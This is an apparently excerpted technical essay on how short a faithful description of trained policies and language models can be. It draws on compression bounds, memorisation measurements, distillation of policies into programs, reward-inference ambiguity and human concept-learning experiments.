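But such sequences are extraordinarily slow to compute. Legg proves that one short, fixed predictor learns every sequence for which some program prints the nth bit within 2ⁿ steps for all large enough n. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps, discards those whose output doesn't match what it has seen, and predicts the next bit of the first remaining program's output. A process that computes its output at a steady pace is well within the time limit. If the world's data come from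 such processes, one short predictor can learn all of them.

Like the short program for perfect chess, this predictor is too slow to use. To guess the next bit after seeing 100, it could need 2²⁰² steps, or about 6 × 10⁶⁰. We can exclude it by counting running time as part of complexity, and Legg notes that the main argument still works, because reversing a bit takes hardly any time. A predictor that learns to predict every sequence up to a high complexity must then be long or slow. The theorem doesn't settle whether a predictor fast enough to use has to be long if it only needs to predict the kinds of data that occur in practice.

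### A short learner plus its experience

Legg's predictors read the whole sequence so far, which means K(p) is the complexity of the learning procedure before it has learned anything. A trained model also contains what it learned, which may be far more complex than the procedure. We can describe a capable policy as a short learning procedure plus its experience, which suggests a reply to the claim that such policies have no short description.

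Lillicrap and Kording argue for this kind of description. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students in deep learning courses come to understand that code. But Lillicrap and Kording write that nobody they know feels they understand how the trained network tells a cat from a dog. They conclude that, at least for the moment, we best understand networks through their architecture, learning rule and training objective. They recommend that neuroscientists approach the brain the same way.

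A description of the learning procedure explains why the network has its abilities, and it lets engineers build another or predict roughly what a change in training would do. Lillicrap and Kording argue that such a description is far more useful than the weights to anyone who wants to alter the system.

However, it is short only if we leave out the experience. For the valve policy, a learning program plus a full set of training examples is longer than the lookup table, because the examples already include the correct action for all 1,024 patterns. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge that most of the information in a capable network comes from the world and can't be communicated in any simple way. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. We couldn't work out these facts from a general principle.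 *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) calls the data set "undeniably non-compact" and raises the question of whether a description of how vision works must always include all of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

A model's training experience can also have a short description. AlphaZero learned only from games against itself, and a Go network trained this way has a short description too. Lillicrap and Kording use Go as an example of a domain with no known compact description, but their claim is about judging a position instantly. Nobody has found a short description of such a network that a person could apply during a game.

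The seed that fixes a network's random starting weights might take only 64 bits, but a reader can't tell what difference it makes without running the training. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, compare training to complex systems in nature, where small initial differences can grow into large ones. Each update to the weights also depends on the results of earlier updates, and the outcome is sensitive to the training data. Even a network's designers, who have full access to the training process, don't fully understand it. Stein and Raidl argue that removing these properties would fundamentally change how networks learn, so some of this opacity may be unavoidable.

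Their argument limits what we can infer from a training recipe, but we can still study the finished network. Chance doesn't always change the mechanism. The maximum-finding networks that Gross and colleagues studied all worked the same way, but the researchers had to look at the weights to find that out, because a recipe doesn't include the algorithm that training will produce. Someone who wants to know how a model closes a quotation mark, or whether a valve policy has exceptions, learns very little from the recipe.

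### Describing a policy by its goal

We can describe a Go program even more briefly by saying only that it plays to win. Dennett calls this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. We treat a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and expect it to do whatever would get it what it wants. The alternative is to work out its behaviour from how it is built.

Orseau, McGregor and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare the two approaches by probability. They call a system a *device* if we describe how it responds to each input, and an *agent* if we describe what it is trying to achieve. Let M_d be the average probability that all the device descriptions give to the observed behaviour, weighted by how plausible each one was beforehand, and let M_g be the same for the goal descriptions. If the two kinds start out equally likely, then

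P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Encoding the behaviour takes log₂(1/M) bits, so the approach with the shorter code is preferred. In the most general version, a description of ℓ bits has a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ).

They discuss three of Dennett's examples informally. A falling stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't account for its curved path. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is clearly an agent by this standard, because its goal can be stated in one short sentence, while a mechanical description would be mostly a long list of weights.

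The calculations use a small grid with walls and balloons of four colours. A device chooses its next move based on its last move and what is in front of it, while an agent heads for one of the balloons. The table gives the number of bits needed to encode various paths.

| Path | As a device | As an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Circling for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 |
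| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 121 | 104 |
| Heading for one balloon, then changing to another | 93 | 44 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

A plain list of moves takes two bits per step, so neither approach saves anything on the random path. The 44-bit figure comes from a version that lets the agent change its goal. If the goal is fixed, describing the path as an agent's takes 133 bits, and the path looks more like a device's.

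These lengths leave out most of what makes a goal useful for prediction, because they don't count the observer's map or the best route it has worked out to every balloon. Orseau and colleagues recognise a related problem, which is that almost anything may look like an agent if computing time is counted for devices but not for agents' planning. To compensate, they suggest doubling the length of each goal.

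Planning is the hard part of chess and Go, so knowing a policy's goal helps much more in predicting the result than in predicting the moves. Suppose a chess policy makes 40 moves in a game, each from about 30 legal ones. Listing its moves takes 196 bits. A decent player who knows that the policy plays to win might narrow each move down to five equally likely candidates, which shortens the list to 93 bits. To predict the moves exactly, the player would have to be as good as the policy. But if the policy beats this player 99% of the time, recording the result of a game between them takes only 0.08 bits on average.

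The corrections also add up over many games. If the policy is a network with 30 million eight-bit weights, it takes 240 million bits to describe. After about 2.6 million games, the weights become a shorter description of the moves than the goal with its corrections.

### Splitting a policy into a goal and a planner

A goal also doesn't distinguish a champion from a beginner, since both play to win. Orseau and colleagues allow for mistakes by giving the agent some chance of a random wrong move, but people's mistakes are often systematic. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) therefore divides a policy π into a reward function R, which scores actions, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. A pair fits the policy if p(R) = π.

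They were interested in programs that infer what people want from what they do. Observation alone can't settle that, because any reward function fits any policy if we choose the planner to suit it. A natural remedy is to prefer the pair with the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann show that at least three absurd pairs are close to the shortest:

- The reward is always zero, and the planner follows π whatever the reward.
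- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.

All three are short because we can build them from the shortest pair that fits. Applying that pair's planner to its reward gives π, and we can build any of the three from π with a few more instructions. In a reasonable language, each is therefore at most a small constant longer than the shortest pair.

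Simplicity doesn't reliably determine even whether a reward is positive or negative. If a planner p and a reward R fit the behaviour, so do −R and a planner that reverses the sign of its reward before applying p. A chess player who wants to win and plans well makes the same moves as one who wants to lose and always chooses what seems worst for that aim. The two descriptions differ by a few instructions. If the extra instructions took ten bits, a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the description length in bits, would favour the sensible pair by about 1,000 to one, but a different description language could favour the other pair.

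Including running time in the measure of complexity doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the first absurd pair does just as well on the measures based on Levin's and Allender's, and that the other two do too if the planner can read the program that computes the reward.

They also conjecture, for three reasons, that the pair we would consider right is much longer than the shortest. A reasonable account of a person has to describe many biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, and even for one person over time. Nobody has yet found a simple method for inferring preferences from behaviour.

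Critics have replied that these points show only that the right pair is complex, and that it could still be the simplest way to generate the person's behaviour, which is complex too. The absurd pairs, which we build from the behaviour, would then all be slightly longer than the right one. The critics add that a similar argument would apply to physics, since we could replace the laws of nature with a law that everything happens exactly as it did. Armstrong has answered that the right pair also determines which actions are mistakes, and that this information adds length unless some short program can extract it from the behaviour. No one has found such a program, but that is weak evidence that none exists. The conjecture remains open, and the critics' reply doesn't affect the near-tie between a reward and its opposite.

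The choice between pairs doesn't affect predictions of what a policy does, because they all give the same actions. It matters when someone wants to serve the policy's goals or improve its planning. With a better planner, the player who wants to win would still win, but the one who wants to lose would start losing. For a trained model, we at least know what reward it received in training, though it may have learned to pursue something else that earned the same reward.

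Looking inside a system can help us choose between explanations that fit the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls with a strong hand against Bob, who has been betting very confidently. Her call makes sense if she wants the money and judges her chances from the cards, but also if she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and judges his hand from his confidence. If we could read her algorithm, we could check whether her estimate comes from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, provided we knew what her internal variables represent.

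## How short the descriptions of capable policies have turned out to be

Legg's theorem doesn't determine how long the description of an actual trained model has to be, so we have to rely on measurements. The length of any description that works is an upper bound. A lower bound is harder to get, because it requires showing that no shorter description could work. Some published figures are neither upper nor lower bounds, although people may quote them as if they were.

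### Compressing the weights

The most obvious description of a language model is a list of its weights, usually at 16 bits each. Rounding the weights more coarsely shortens the list. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, used versions of Meta's LLaMA2 models with two to four bits per weight. At two bits, the model with 7 billion weights takes about 14 billion bits instead of 112 billion, and the model with 70 billion weights takes about 140 billion. They report that the compressed models still write good text.

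These lengths are upper bounds for the compressed models, and they cover every layer as well as the output. For the original models, they show only that an approximate description of that length exists. A much shorter one might work just as well.

Lotfi and colleagues wanted short descriptions because these guarantee that a model will do nearly as well on new data as on its training data. If a model takes C bits to describe and m is the number of training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ

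expected error ≤ training error + Δ √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2m],

where Δ is the size of the range in which the error can lie. The guarantee holds because few models have short descriptions, so it is unlikely that one of them fits the training data by luck. The last term grows with the square root of C, so a description ten times as long makes it about 3.2 times as large. This is why the guarantee for the larger LLaMA2 model is weaker (an error of at most 6.39 bits per token, against 4.28 for the smaller one), although the larger model predicts text better.

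In an earlier paper from the same group, *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) needed a much shorter description because they counted each document, rather than each token, as one example. With so few examples, the guarantee is worthless unless C is very small. They therefore started a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights from random values and let training adjust only a short list of numbers, which determined every change to the weights when combined with fixed random matrices. Since a seed can regenerate the starting weights and the matrices, only the short list has to be written down.

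The guarantee then became meaningful, but the model became much worse. Its error on new text was 10.53 bits per token, compared with 4.35 for a normally trained model. That is like choosing among about 1,500 equally likely tokens instead of 20. The model also often wrote ungrammatical text. A reader would learn nothing from the short list, because each number in it changes a huge number of weights in a random pattern.

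They also found that the guarantee improved slightly for models of up to 849 million weights, from 12.12 bits to between 11.95 and 12.10, and concluded that larger models are more compressible. The improvement depends on treating the network's design and random starting values as known, so that a larger network takes no more bits to describe.

A comparison with lookup tables gives clearer evidence that trained models have found regularities. In the later paper, Lotfi and colleagues built tables of how often each token follows the previous k tokens, and trained GPT-2 models limited to a context of k tokens. They calculated the guarantee, which depends on both description length and accuracy, for the tables and the models.

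| Previous tokens visible | Lookup table (bits per token) | GPT-2 (bits per token) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 11.3 | 13.9 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 15.3 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 22.4 | 7.9 |

Random guessing scores 15.6. With four visible tokens, the table has so many entries that its guarantee is worse than that score, while the network's guarantee keeps improving.

### A lower bound from random data

Researchers can obtain a lower bound by training a model on data that they know can't be compressed. Suppose a model learns some random sequences that take H bits to write out, and its predictions let us encode them in only L bits. Random sequences almost never have a description much shorter than H bits, so if we apply the inequality of Suzuki and Wang to the whole data set, we get, apart from small terms,

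length of the model's description ≥ H − L.

With thousands of random sequences, this minimum can be far longer than the page or so that a single answer requires. The minimum applies even to explanations that match only the model's outputs.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured H − L for small GPT-2-style models. Each training sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits. As they added sequences, the amount a model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

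The largest model in this comparison had 6.86 million weights and memorised 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete sequences. Its weights take 110 million bits to store at 16 bits each. The shortest complete description of the model's behaviour is therefore between 25 million and 110 million bits long, so a complete explanation can be at most about 4.4 times shorter than the weights.

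The number of bits per weight depends on the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the test with random labels and a family of very small transformers, and found only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per weight. Morris and colleagues note that their own figure is a lower bound on what a network could store, since training may not find the best way to store the data.

### What a full model would require

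Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual information models store, instead of how much they store of exact sequences. They trained models on biographies of invented people, written in varied wording, with a random birth date, university, employer and other details for each person. They used each model's accuracy on these facts to calculate the smallest number of bits it must contain. Models of many shapes and sizes reached about 2 bits per weight, provided each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training.

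At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights can hold 14 billion bits of facts, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. A complete account of such a model would need at least 14 billion bits. At 20,000 bits a page, that is 700,000 pages, which would take eight years to read at two minutes a page for eight hours a day.

This minimum applies only to a model that is full of facts, and an ordinary language model may be far from full. When each fact appeared only 100 times, storage fell to 1 bit per weight. When seven-eighths of the training text was also junk, storage of the useful facts fell by another factor of 20. A model with 7 billion weights would then hold about 350 million bits of useful facts, although a complete account would also have to include whatever it had kept of the junk. (Starting each useful passage with a marker, much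 as a web page comes with the name of its site, reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.)

The two-bit versions of LLaMA2 also suggest that those models either weren't full or lost many facts in compression. At two bits per weight, 14 billion bits of facts would leave no room for grammar or anything else. When Allen-Zhu and Li compressed full models, eight bits per weight preserved everything, but four bits left only 0.7 bits of facts per weight. A model might lose many rare facts with hardly any change in its average score on ordinary text, so "little loss" on such a score doesn't mean that the compressed model has kept the same facts.

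Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorise details of individual passages until they run out of capacity. With more data, they memorise less about particular passages and learn more general patterns. Modern models train on far more text than they could store. For example, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 32 gigabytes and was trained on about 7 terabytes. So the figures of 2 and 3.6 bits per weight are lower bounds on description length for models trained on invented facts or random sequences. For an ordinary language model, they are only estimates of capacity, not upper or lower bounds on description length.

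### Separating the facts from the procedure

Part of a very long description may be a list that nobody needs to read in full. The invented biographies are a convenient example because we can count both the list and the rest of the description.

Suppose a model has learned facts about ten million people. Each person has one of 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects and 263 employers. The employer determines the city where the person works, so that city needs no extra bits. With one bit for the pronoun, each person's details take 47.6 bits. Specifying which ten million of 160 million possible names were used adds 5.4 bits per person. Together, the names and details take about 530 million bits, which at two bits per weight would fill a model with 265 million weights.

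The rest of the description is a procedure for turning a row of the table into a biography. Allen-Zhu and Li used 50 sentence patterns for each of six attributes. At 60 characters each, the 300 patterns take 144,000 bits, less than 0.03% of the length of the table. Predicting the model's output about one person requires only the procedure and that person's row. The description covers the model's outputs, apart from its mistakes, but it doesn't explain how the weights store the facts or how the model retrieves the right one.

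There is some evidence that procedures take up much less room than facts in ordinary language models, though nobody has divided one this neatly. Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on number sequences generated by short arithmetic expressions and on the same numbers in random order. As they rounded the weights more coarsely, the models forgot the random sequences far sooner than the structured ones. The researchers connect this with another group's finding that, as models get smaller, they lose recall of facts before the ability to learn from examples in a prompt.

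The experiment doesn't measure how many bits a large model's procedures need. Its expressions were short by design, and much of what a language model learns fits neither category well. For example, no short rule determines which words sound natural together, but these combinations are hardly a list of separate facts either.

### Policies that fit in a few lines

Some control policies have much shorter descriptions than neural networks. In 2018, several groups showed that decision trees, short programs or simple formulas could replace the networks on some control tasks. One group used trees because their safety is easier to prove, and another found that linear formulas could make simulated robots walk.

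Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) compared such replacements on a larger scale in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They used distillation, training about 40,000 simpler policies to imitate neural networks that already performed well on 16 tasks: eight classic control problems, four simulated robots and four Atari games. The simpler policies were linear formulas, decision trees with 4 to 128 nodes, trees whose tests combine several inputs, and very small neural networks.

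Training the simple policy to copy the original network's actions in situations the network had reached worked poorly. It worked better to run the simple policy, record the situations it reached, run the network on those situations to get its actions, and train the simple policy again. This is probably because the simple policy then learns what to do after its own mistakes.

One of the formulas is for a car in a valley that is too weak to drive straight up the hill. With x for position and v for velocity, the policy calculates

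- push left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
- do nothing: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.630
- push right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

and takes the action with the highest score. The nine numbers take about 144 bits at this precision. Near the bottom of the valley, where x is about −0.5, the policy pushes right unless the car is moving left faster than about 0.009, in which case it pushes left. (At close to top speed to the right, it does nothing.) So the formulas come close to a rule that anyone can remember, which is to push the way the car is already going.

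### Measuring the simple policies

Kohler and colleagues compared different kinds of policy without human readers by measuring the size of each policy's program in bytes and the time the program took to choose an action. These measurements stand in for Lipton's two quantities, the size of a model and the work of running it once. They first rewrote every policy as plain Python, with each operation spelled out. Without this step, policies of the same kind got almost the same measurements even when one had many more parameters than another.

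The ranking depended on the measure, since trees ran faster than small neural networks but the networks could be shorter. This agrees with Lipton's argument that a compact network may be easier to read than a deep tree, although the study had no human readers and so is not direct evidence of readability.

Simple policies almost always matched the original networks on the classic control problems, but on average they fell short on the robots and Atari games. No one kind of policy was best on every task. A small neural network gave the best balance of simplicity and reward for landing a simulated spacecraft, while a tree did so for Pong. In Seaquest, an Atari game in which the policy takes 180 numbers as input and has 18 possible actions, none of the simple policies reached the required score. The number of inputs was the best predictor of how simple a good policy could be.

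Making a policy simpler didn't always reduce its reward. On the landing task, policies could be simplified up to a point without losing reward, and in Pong only the simpler policies succeeded. Simplicity may help a policy to generalise, as Kohler and colleagues suggest. But the network that the policies imitated plays Pong well, so complexity itself can't prevent success. The more complex imitations may just have been harder to train.

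These results give upper bounds on how long a policy must be to perform well. They don't bound the length of a faithful explanation of the original network, because the study compared rewards, and two policies can earn the same reward while choosing different actions. If the network stays in use, we still need to check how often it and the simple policy choose the same action. This check is unnecessary if the simple policy replaces the network, since the policy is then its own explanation.

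The figures for Atari also leave out vision. The simple policies received the positions of objects, only 20 numbers for Pong, instead of pixels. A complete description of a policy that plays from the screen would have to include a way to find the ball and the paddles.

Short programs can also be strong policies. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, studied programs for MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which players gather resources, train units and fight. Programs of this general kind had won its last three competitions. A learning algorithm wrote one example, which has ten lines and fewer than 200 characters, or about 1,500 bits. It first trains up to two workers, then attacks anything in range, and then spends what is left on stronger units and buildings.

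The program is so short partly because its language has commands such as "harvest" and "attack the closest enemy". Each command involves a lot of calculation about where to move. A reader who knows the game doesn't need those details, but a description in a general-purpose language would be longer because it would have to spell them out.

### Chess, in whole and in part

Some descriptions of good chess play are very short but too slow to use, such as the 4,000-bit search program. Fast ones are much longer. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) examines a network with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level (rated 2750) without searching ahead. At 16 bits per weight, describing its policy takes at most 4.3 billion bits. In Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting order, the network plays closer to amateur level. So even this long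 description captures strong play only in the kinds of position that arise from the usual start.

Chess experts found the early trees hard to understand, even though the trees covered only endgames and, according to Ai and colleagues, used board features that people had carefully chosen. The later system, with about seven clauses per definition, learned optimal play, but only for positions at most one step from the end, so its readable description covered much less of the game.

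Another approach is to explain only the parts of a strong policy that people don't already know. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can be read from AlphaZero's internal activity, although AlphaZero was trained without human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players lack and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

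They represented a concept as a direction v in the network's activity. For a position where AlphaZero preferred one line of play to another, they looked for the v with the smallest total size of entries (which leaves most entries at zero) that satisfied

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻

at every step t, where zₜ⁺ is the activity along the preferred line and zₜ⁻ the activity along the worse one. They then kept only the concepts that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, which removed 97.6% of them. Of the rest, they removed another 27.1% because AlphaZero's games didn't account for them consistently better than human games did.

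Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first tried to solve puzzles on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated or described the concepts in words.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
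| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51, counting an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That seems too small, because the variation between concepts, with eight gains, three ties and two losses, implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain may still be statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

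The grandmasters also had no comparison group. With the weaker version of AlphaZero, the researchers checked that examples of a concept helped more than random positions from AlphaZero's games. They didn't do this with the grandmasters, who might have improved because the first puzzles taught them to look for unusual moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call the study a proof of concept.

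If the gains are real, the grandmasters learned each concept from very little material. Specifying a legal chess position takes about 150 bits, and a line of 20 moves takes about 100 more, so four solved puzzles take roughly 1,000 bits. That was enough only because the grandmasters already knew so much about chess. Nor is 1,000 bits an upper bound on the length of a concept, since they still missed about half of the new puzzles. Schut and colleagues found it hard to put the concepts into words without oversimplifying them. In one example, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a small weakness near the enemy king. That weakness later makes it worthwhile to give up the queen for two lesser pieces and a long-term advantage.

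### Narrow tasks and general models

The lengths vary enormously, but so does the amount of behaviour that the descriptions cover.

| What the description covers | Length in bits | Kind of bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A policy for driving a car out of a valley | 144 | Upper |
| A strategy for MicroRTS | 1,500 | Upper, in a language made for the game |
| Random sequences in a model with 6.86 million weights | 25 million | Lower |
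| Grandmaster-level chess without search | 4.3 billion | Upper |
| LLaMA2 with 7 billion weights, at two bits each | 14 billion | Upper, for the compressed model |

We can't infer from the first two rows that a general model has a short description. The nine-edge circuit for closing a quotation mark is no better evidence, because it covers only one small thing its model does. The last row is only an upper bound, so it doesn't show that a general model needs billions of bits.

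A general model might instead have a large collection of short explanations. The compressed LLaMA2 model's 14 billion bits would hold about nine million programs the length of the MicroRTS strategy. Someone interested in one behaviour might then have to read only a few lines, even if nobody could read the whole collection.

Results from 2026 only slightly narrow the gap between describing single behaviours and describing whole models. The parameter decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues covers a whole language model with 67 million weights, but its subcomponents, about 10,000 of them, contain between 15 and 38 million numbers.

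*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses the number of facts a model knows to estimate its size when its weights are secret. A similar count could give a lower bound on the length of a complete description of a real general model, without any assumption about how much of the model's capacity is used. A birth date within a period of 200 years takes about 16 bits, so a model that knows the birth dates of a million people can't have a complete description much shorter than 16 million bits. But most of that minimum could be a table of dates, and we couldn't infer from the count how long the rest of the description has to be.

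## Description length and what people find hard to learn

A description's length in bits matters to a reader only if people find shorter descriptions easier to learn. Psychologists have tested this since the early 1960s, mostly by teaching people categories or sequences whose shortest descriptions differ in length.

### Six types of category

Some categories seem simpler than others. Sigman (2004) shows this in *Bridging Psychology and Mathematics* with a set of eight objects, each of which is small or large, yellow or red, and a circle or a triangle. "All the circles" is easier to state, and probably to remember, than a mixture of small circles and large yellow objects.

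There are 70 ways to put four of the eight objects in a category. Many differ only in which feature plays which part, and treating those as the same leaves six types. In 1961 Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins counted how many errors people made before they could classify the objects reliably. Type I was the easiest, then Type II, then Types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and finally Type VI.

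Feldman pointed out in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000) that this order matches the length of the shortest logical formula for each category. A category's Boolean complexity is the total number of times features appear in the shortest formula that defines it using *and*, *or* and *not*.

| Type | Example | Feldman's length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Circles | 1 |
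| II | Small circles and large triangles | 4 |
| III | Small yellow objects and red circles | 6 |
| IV | Objects with at least two of the features small, yellow and circular | 6 |
| V | Circles, but with the large red triangle in place of the large red circle | 6 |
| VI | Objects with an odd number of the features small, yellow and circular | 10 |

Type VI is the parity rule of the valve policy, with three features instead of ten sensors.

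Feldman then tested 41 types of category, with three or four features and two to four examples. The objects were drawings of amoebas whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. Participants saw all the amoebas at once for 10 to 20 seconds, with examples of a species separated from non-examples. They then classified the amoebas one by one. Accuracy was lower for categories with longer formulas. People also did better when the smaller group was labelled "examples" than when the larger group was. Together the two effects explained about half of the variance in accuracy.

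Formula length can't account for the effect of the labels, because the formulas for a category and its opposite always have the same length. When Feldman looked at each family of categories separately, length explained between 37% and 98% of the variance. The high figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because two of the six families had only three types each, and three points often lie close to a line.

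Feldman's lengths were also too high for nine of the 41 types, because he shortened the formulas by factoring them, which doesn't always find the shortest one. Vigo (2006), in *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, used a more thorough method and found that the corrected lengths no longer predict the order of the six types. Type IV needs only five mentions, "(small and yellow) or (circular and (small or yellow))", and Type III needs only four, "(yellow and small) or (red and circular)". Type III should therefore be as easy as Type II, but people find it harder.

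One could reply that people don't find the shortest formula either, and *Complexity minimization in rule-based category learning* (2007) reported evidence that people use rules longer than the minimum. But difficulty would then depend on how people search for rules as well as on how short a rule could be.

Vigo (2009), in *Categorical invariance and structural complexity in human concept learning*, also accounts for the six types, but without formulas. For each feature, Vigo measures the share of a category's members that still belong to it after we change that feature. For "circles", changing the size or the colour keeps every member in the category, while changing the shape removes them all, so the shares are 1, 1 and 0. Treated as coordinates, these shares are at a distance of √2, or 1.41, from zero. The distance is 1 for Type II, 0.87 for Types III and IV, 0.71 for Type V and 0 for Type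 VI, which is close to the order that Shepard and colleagues observed. The full model also includes the category's size, and Vigo reports that it predicts both the difficulty of Feldman's 41 types and the effect of the labels, with no adjustable parameters.

Other psychologists doubt that people form rules at all. According to *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning*, most theories assume that people store individual examples and compare new objects with them. So the results for categories show that people are sensitive to regularity, but are weak evidence that they look for the shortest description.

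### Remembering sequences

Experiments with sequences provide better evidence, because people have to remember something that may be too long to store item by item. In *The language of geometry*, Amalric, Wang and colleagues (2017) showed participants a dot moving between the corners of an octagon and asked them to predict where it would go next.

They measured each sequence by the length of its shortest description in a small language. The language has instructions for moving one or two corners round an octagon in either direction, reflecting the position in any of four axes, and jumping to the opposite corner. It can also repeat a group of instructions, and repeat that repetition from a new starting point. A square is "move two corners, four times", and a path through all eight corners can be "draw a square twice, starting one corner further on the second time". Each instruction adds a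 fixed amount to the length, and repeating something n times adds an amount proportional to log n. Moving steadily round the octagon has a length of 5, and the most irregular sequences have a length of 16.

Adults got 2.5% of predictions wrong for the steady sequence and 59.5% wrong for irregular ones. The table gives the average rank correlation between description length and errors, where 1 would mean that longer descriptions always went with more errors.

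| Group | Participants | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| French adults | 23 | 0.75 |
| French preschoolers, aged about five | 47 | 0.51 |
| Munduruku teenagers and adults | 20 | 0.59 |

The Munduruku are an indigenous people of the Amazon whose language has few words for geometry, and these volunteers had little schooling. The correlation in this group makes it unlikely that the adults' results simply reflect geometry lessons.

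Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2021), in *A theory of memory for binary sequences*, reduced the same language to two positions and applied it to sequences of two sounds, A and B. The only operations are staying with the same sound, switching to the other, and repeating. AAABBB and AAABBBAAABBB have the same complexity, although the second is twice as long. Participants heard a sequence many times and had to notice when one sound was wrong. The researchers combined speed and errors into a single score in milliseconds.

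Across ten sequences of 16 sounds, complexity correlated at 0.98 with average performance and at 0.94 with people's ratings of the sequences' complexity. For sequences of 12 sounds, the correlations fell to 0.63 and 0.61. People also notice a wrong sound more easily if it produces a rare transition, such as two Bs in a row when B has always followed A. The next table shows the effect of complexity after allowing for this.

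| Sounds in the sequence | Sequences analysed | Extra milliseconds per unit of complexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 10 | 52 |
| 12 | 12 | 24 |
| 8 | 35 | 11 |
| 6 | 31 | 1 (not significant) |

People probably remember six sounds as they are, so a shorter description gives them no advantage. The advantage did appear with eight sounds and with eight flashes of light, which suggests that it isn't specific to hearing. If explanations work the same way, saving a few symbols will help readers only when an explanation is too long to hold in mind as it stands.

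### Which operations people treat as basic

All these predictions depend on the language the researchers assumed. When Amalric and colleagues removed the reflections from their language, the correlation for adults fell from 0.75 to 0.51.

Experiments can help to identify the right language for measuring description length, for example by testing how easily people learn exclusive-or. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, compare "red or square" with "red or square, but not both". The second is much longer in a language made of *and*, *or* and *not*. If the mind had exclusive-or as a basic operation, the two would be equally long and should be equally easy to learn.

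The six types of category give the same kind of test. If exclusive-or were a basic operation, describing Type VI would take only three mentions of features, while Types III and IV would still take at least four. Types III and IV should then be harder to learn than Type VI, but people find Type VI the hardest of all. This suggests that people don't have exclusive-or as a basic operation, or that they find it hard to use.

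Piantadosi and colleagues tested the question on a much larger scale, with 1,596 participants and 108 concepts. Participants saw up to five shapes at a time and guessed which were "wudsy", a made-up word whose meaning they had to infer from the correct answers. The researchers built a model of a learner for each of several possible mental languages. Each language gives every operation a probability, and rules that use improbable operations start at a disadvantage, much as if they were longer. The researchers fitted these probabilities to the answers for one list of examples per concept and tested the models on a second list.

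The languages that best predicted how people learn had more logical operations than they needed. A language with only the Sheffer stroke ("not both") would therefore be a poor model of the mind, even though it needs only one operation. The best-predicting languages could also express "there is an object such that" and "for every object", but not the corresponding statements about properties.

The choice makes a large difference. Carcassi and Szymanik (2022), in *Neural Networks Track the Logical Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, counted 358 logical languages that can express every category and that give different sets of lengths. "p and q" is among the shortest formulas in some of them. In a language with only *not*, *or* and exclusive-or, it becomes "not (not p or not q)", which is among the longest for two features. (Their experiments measured how easily neural networks learn categories,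 not people.)

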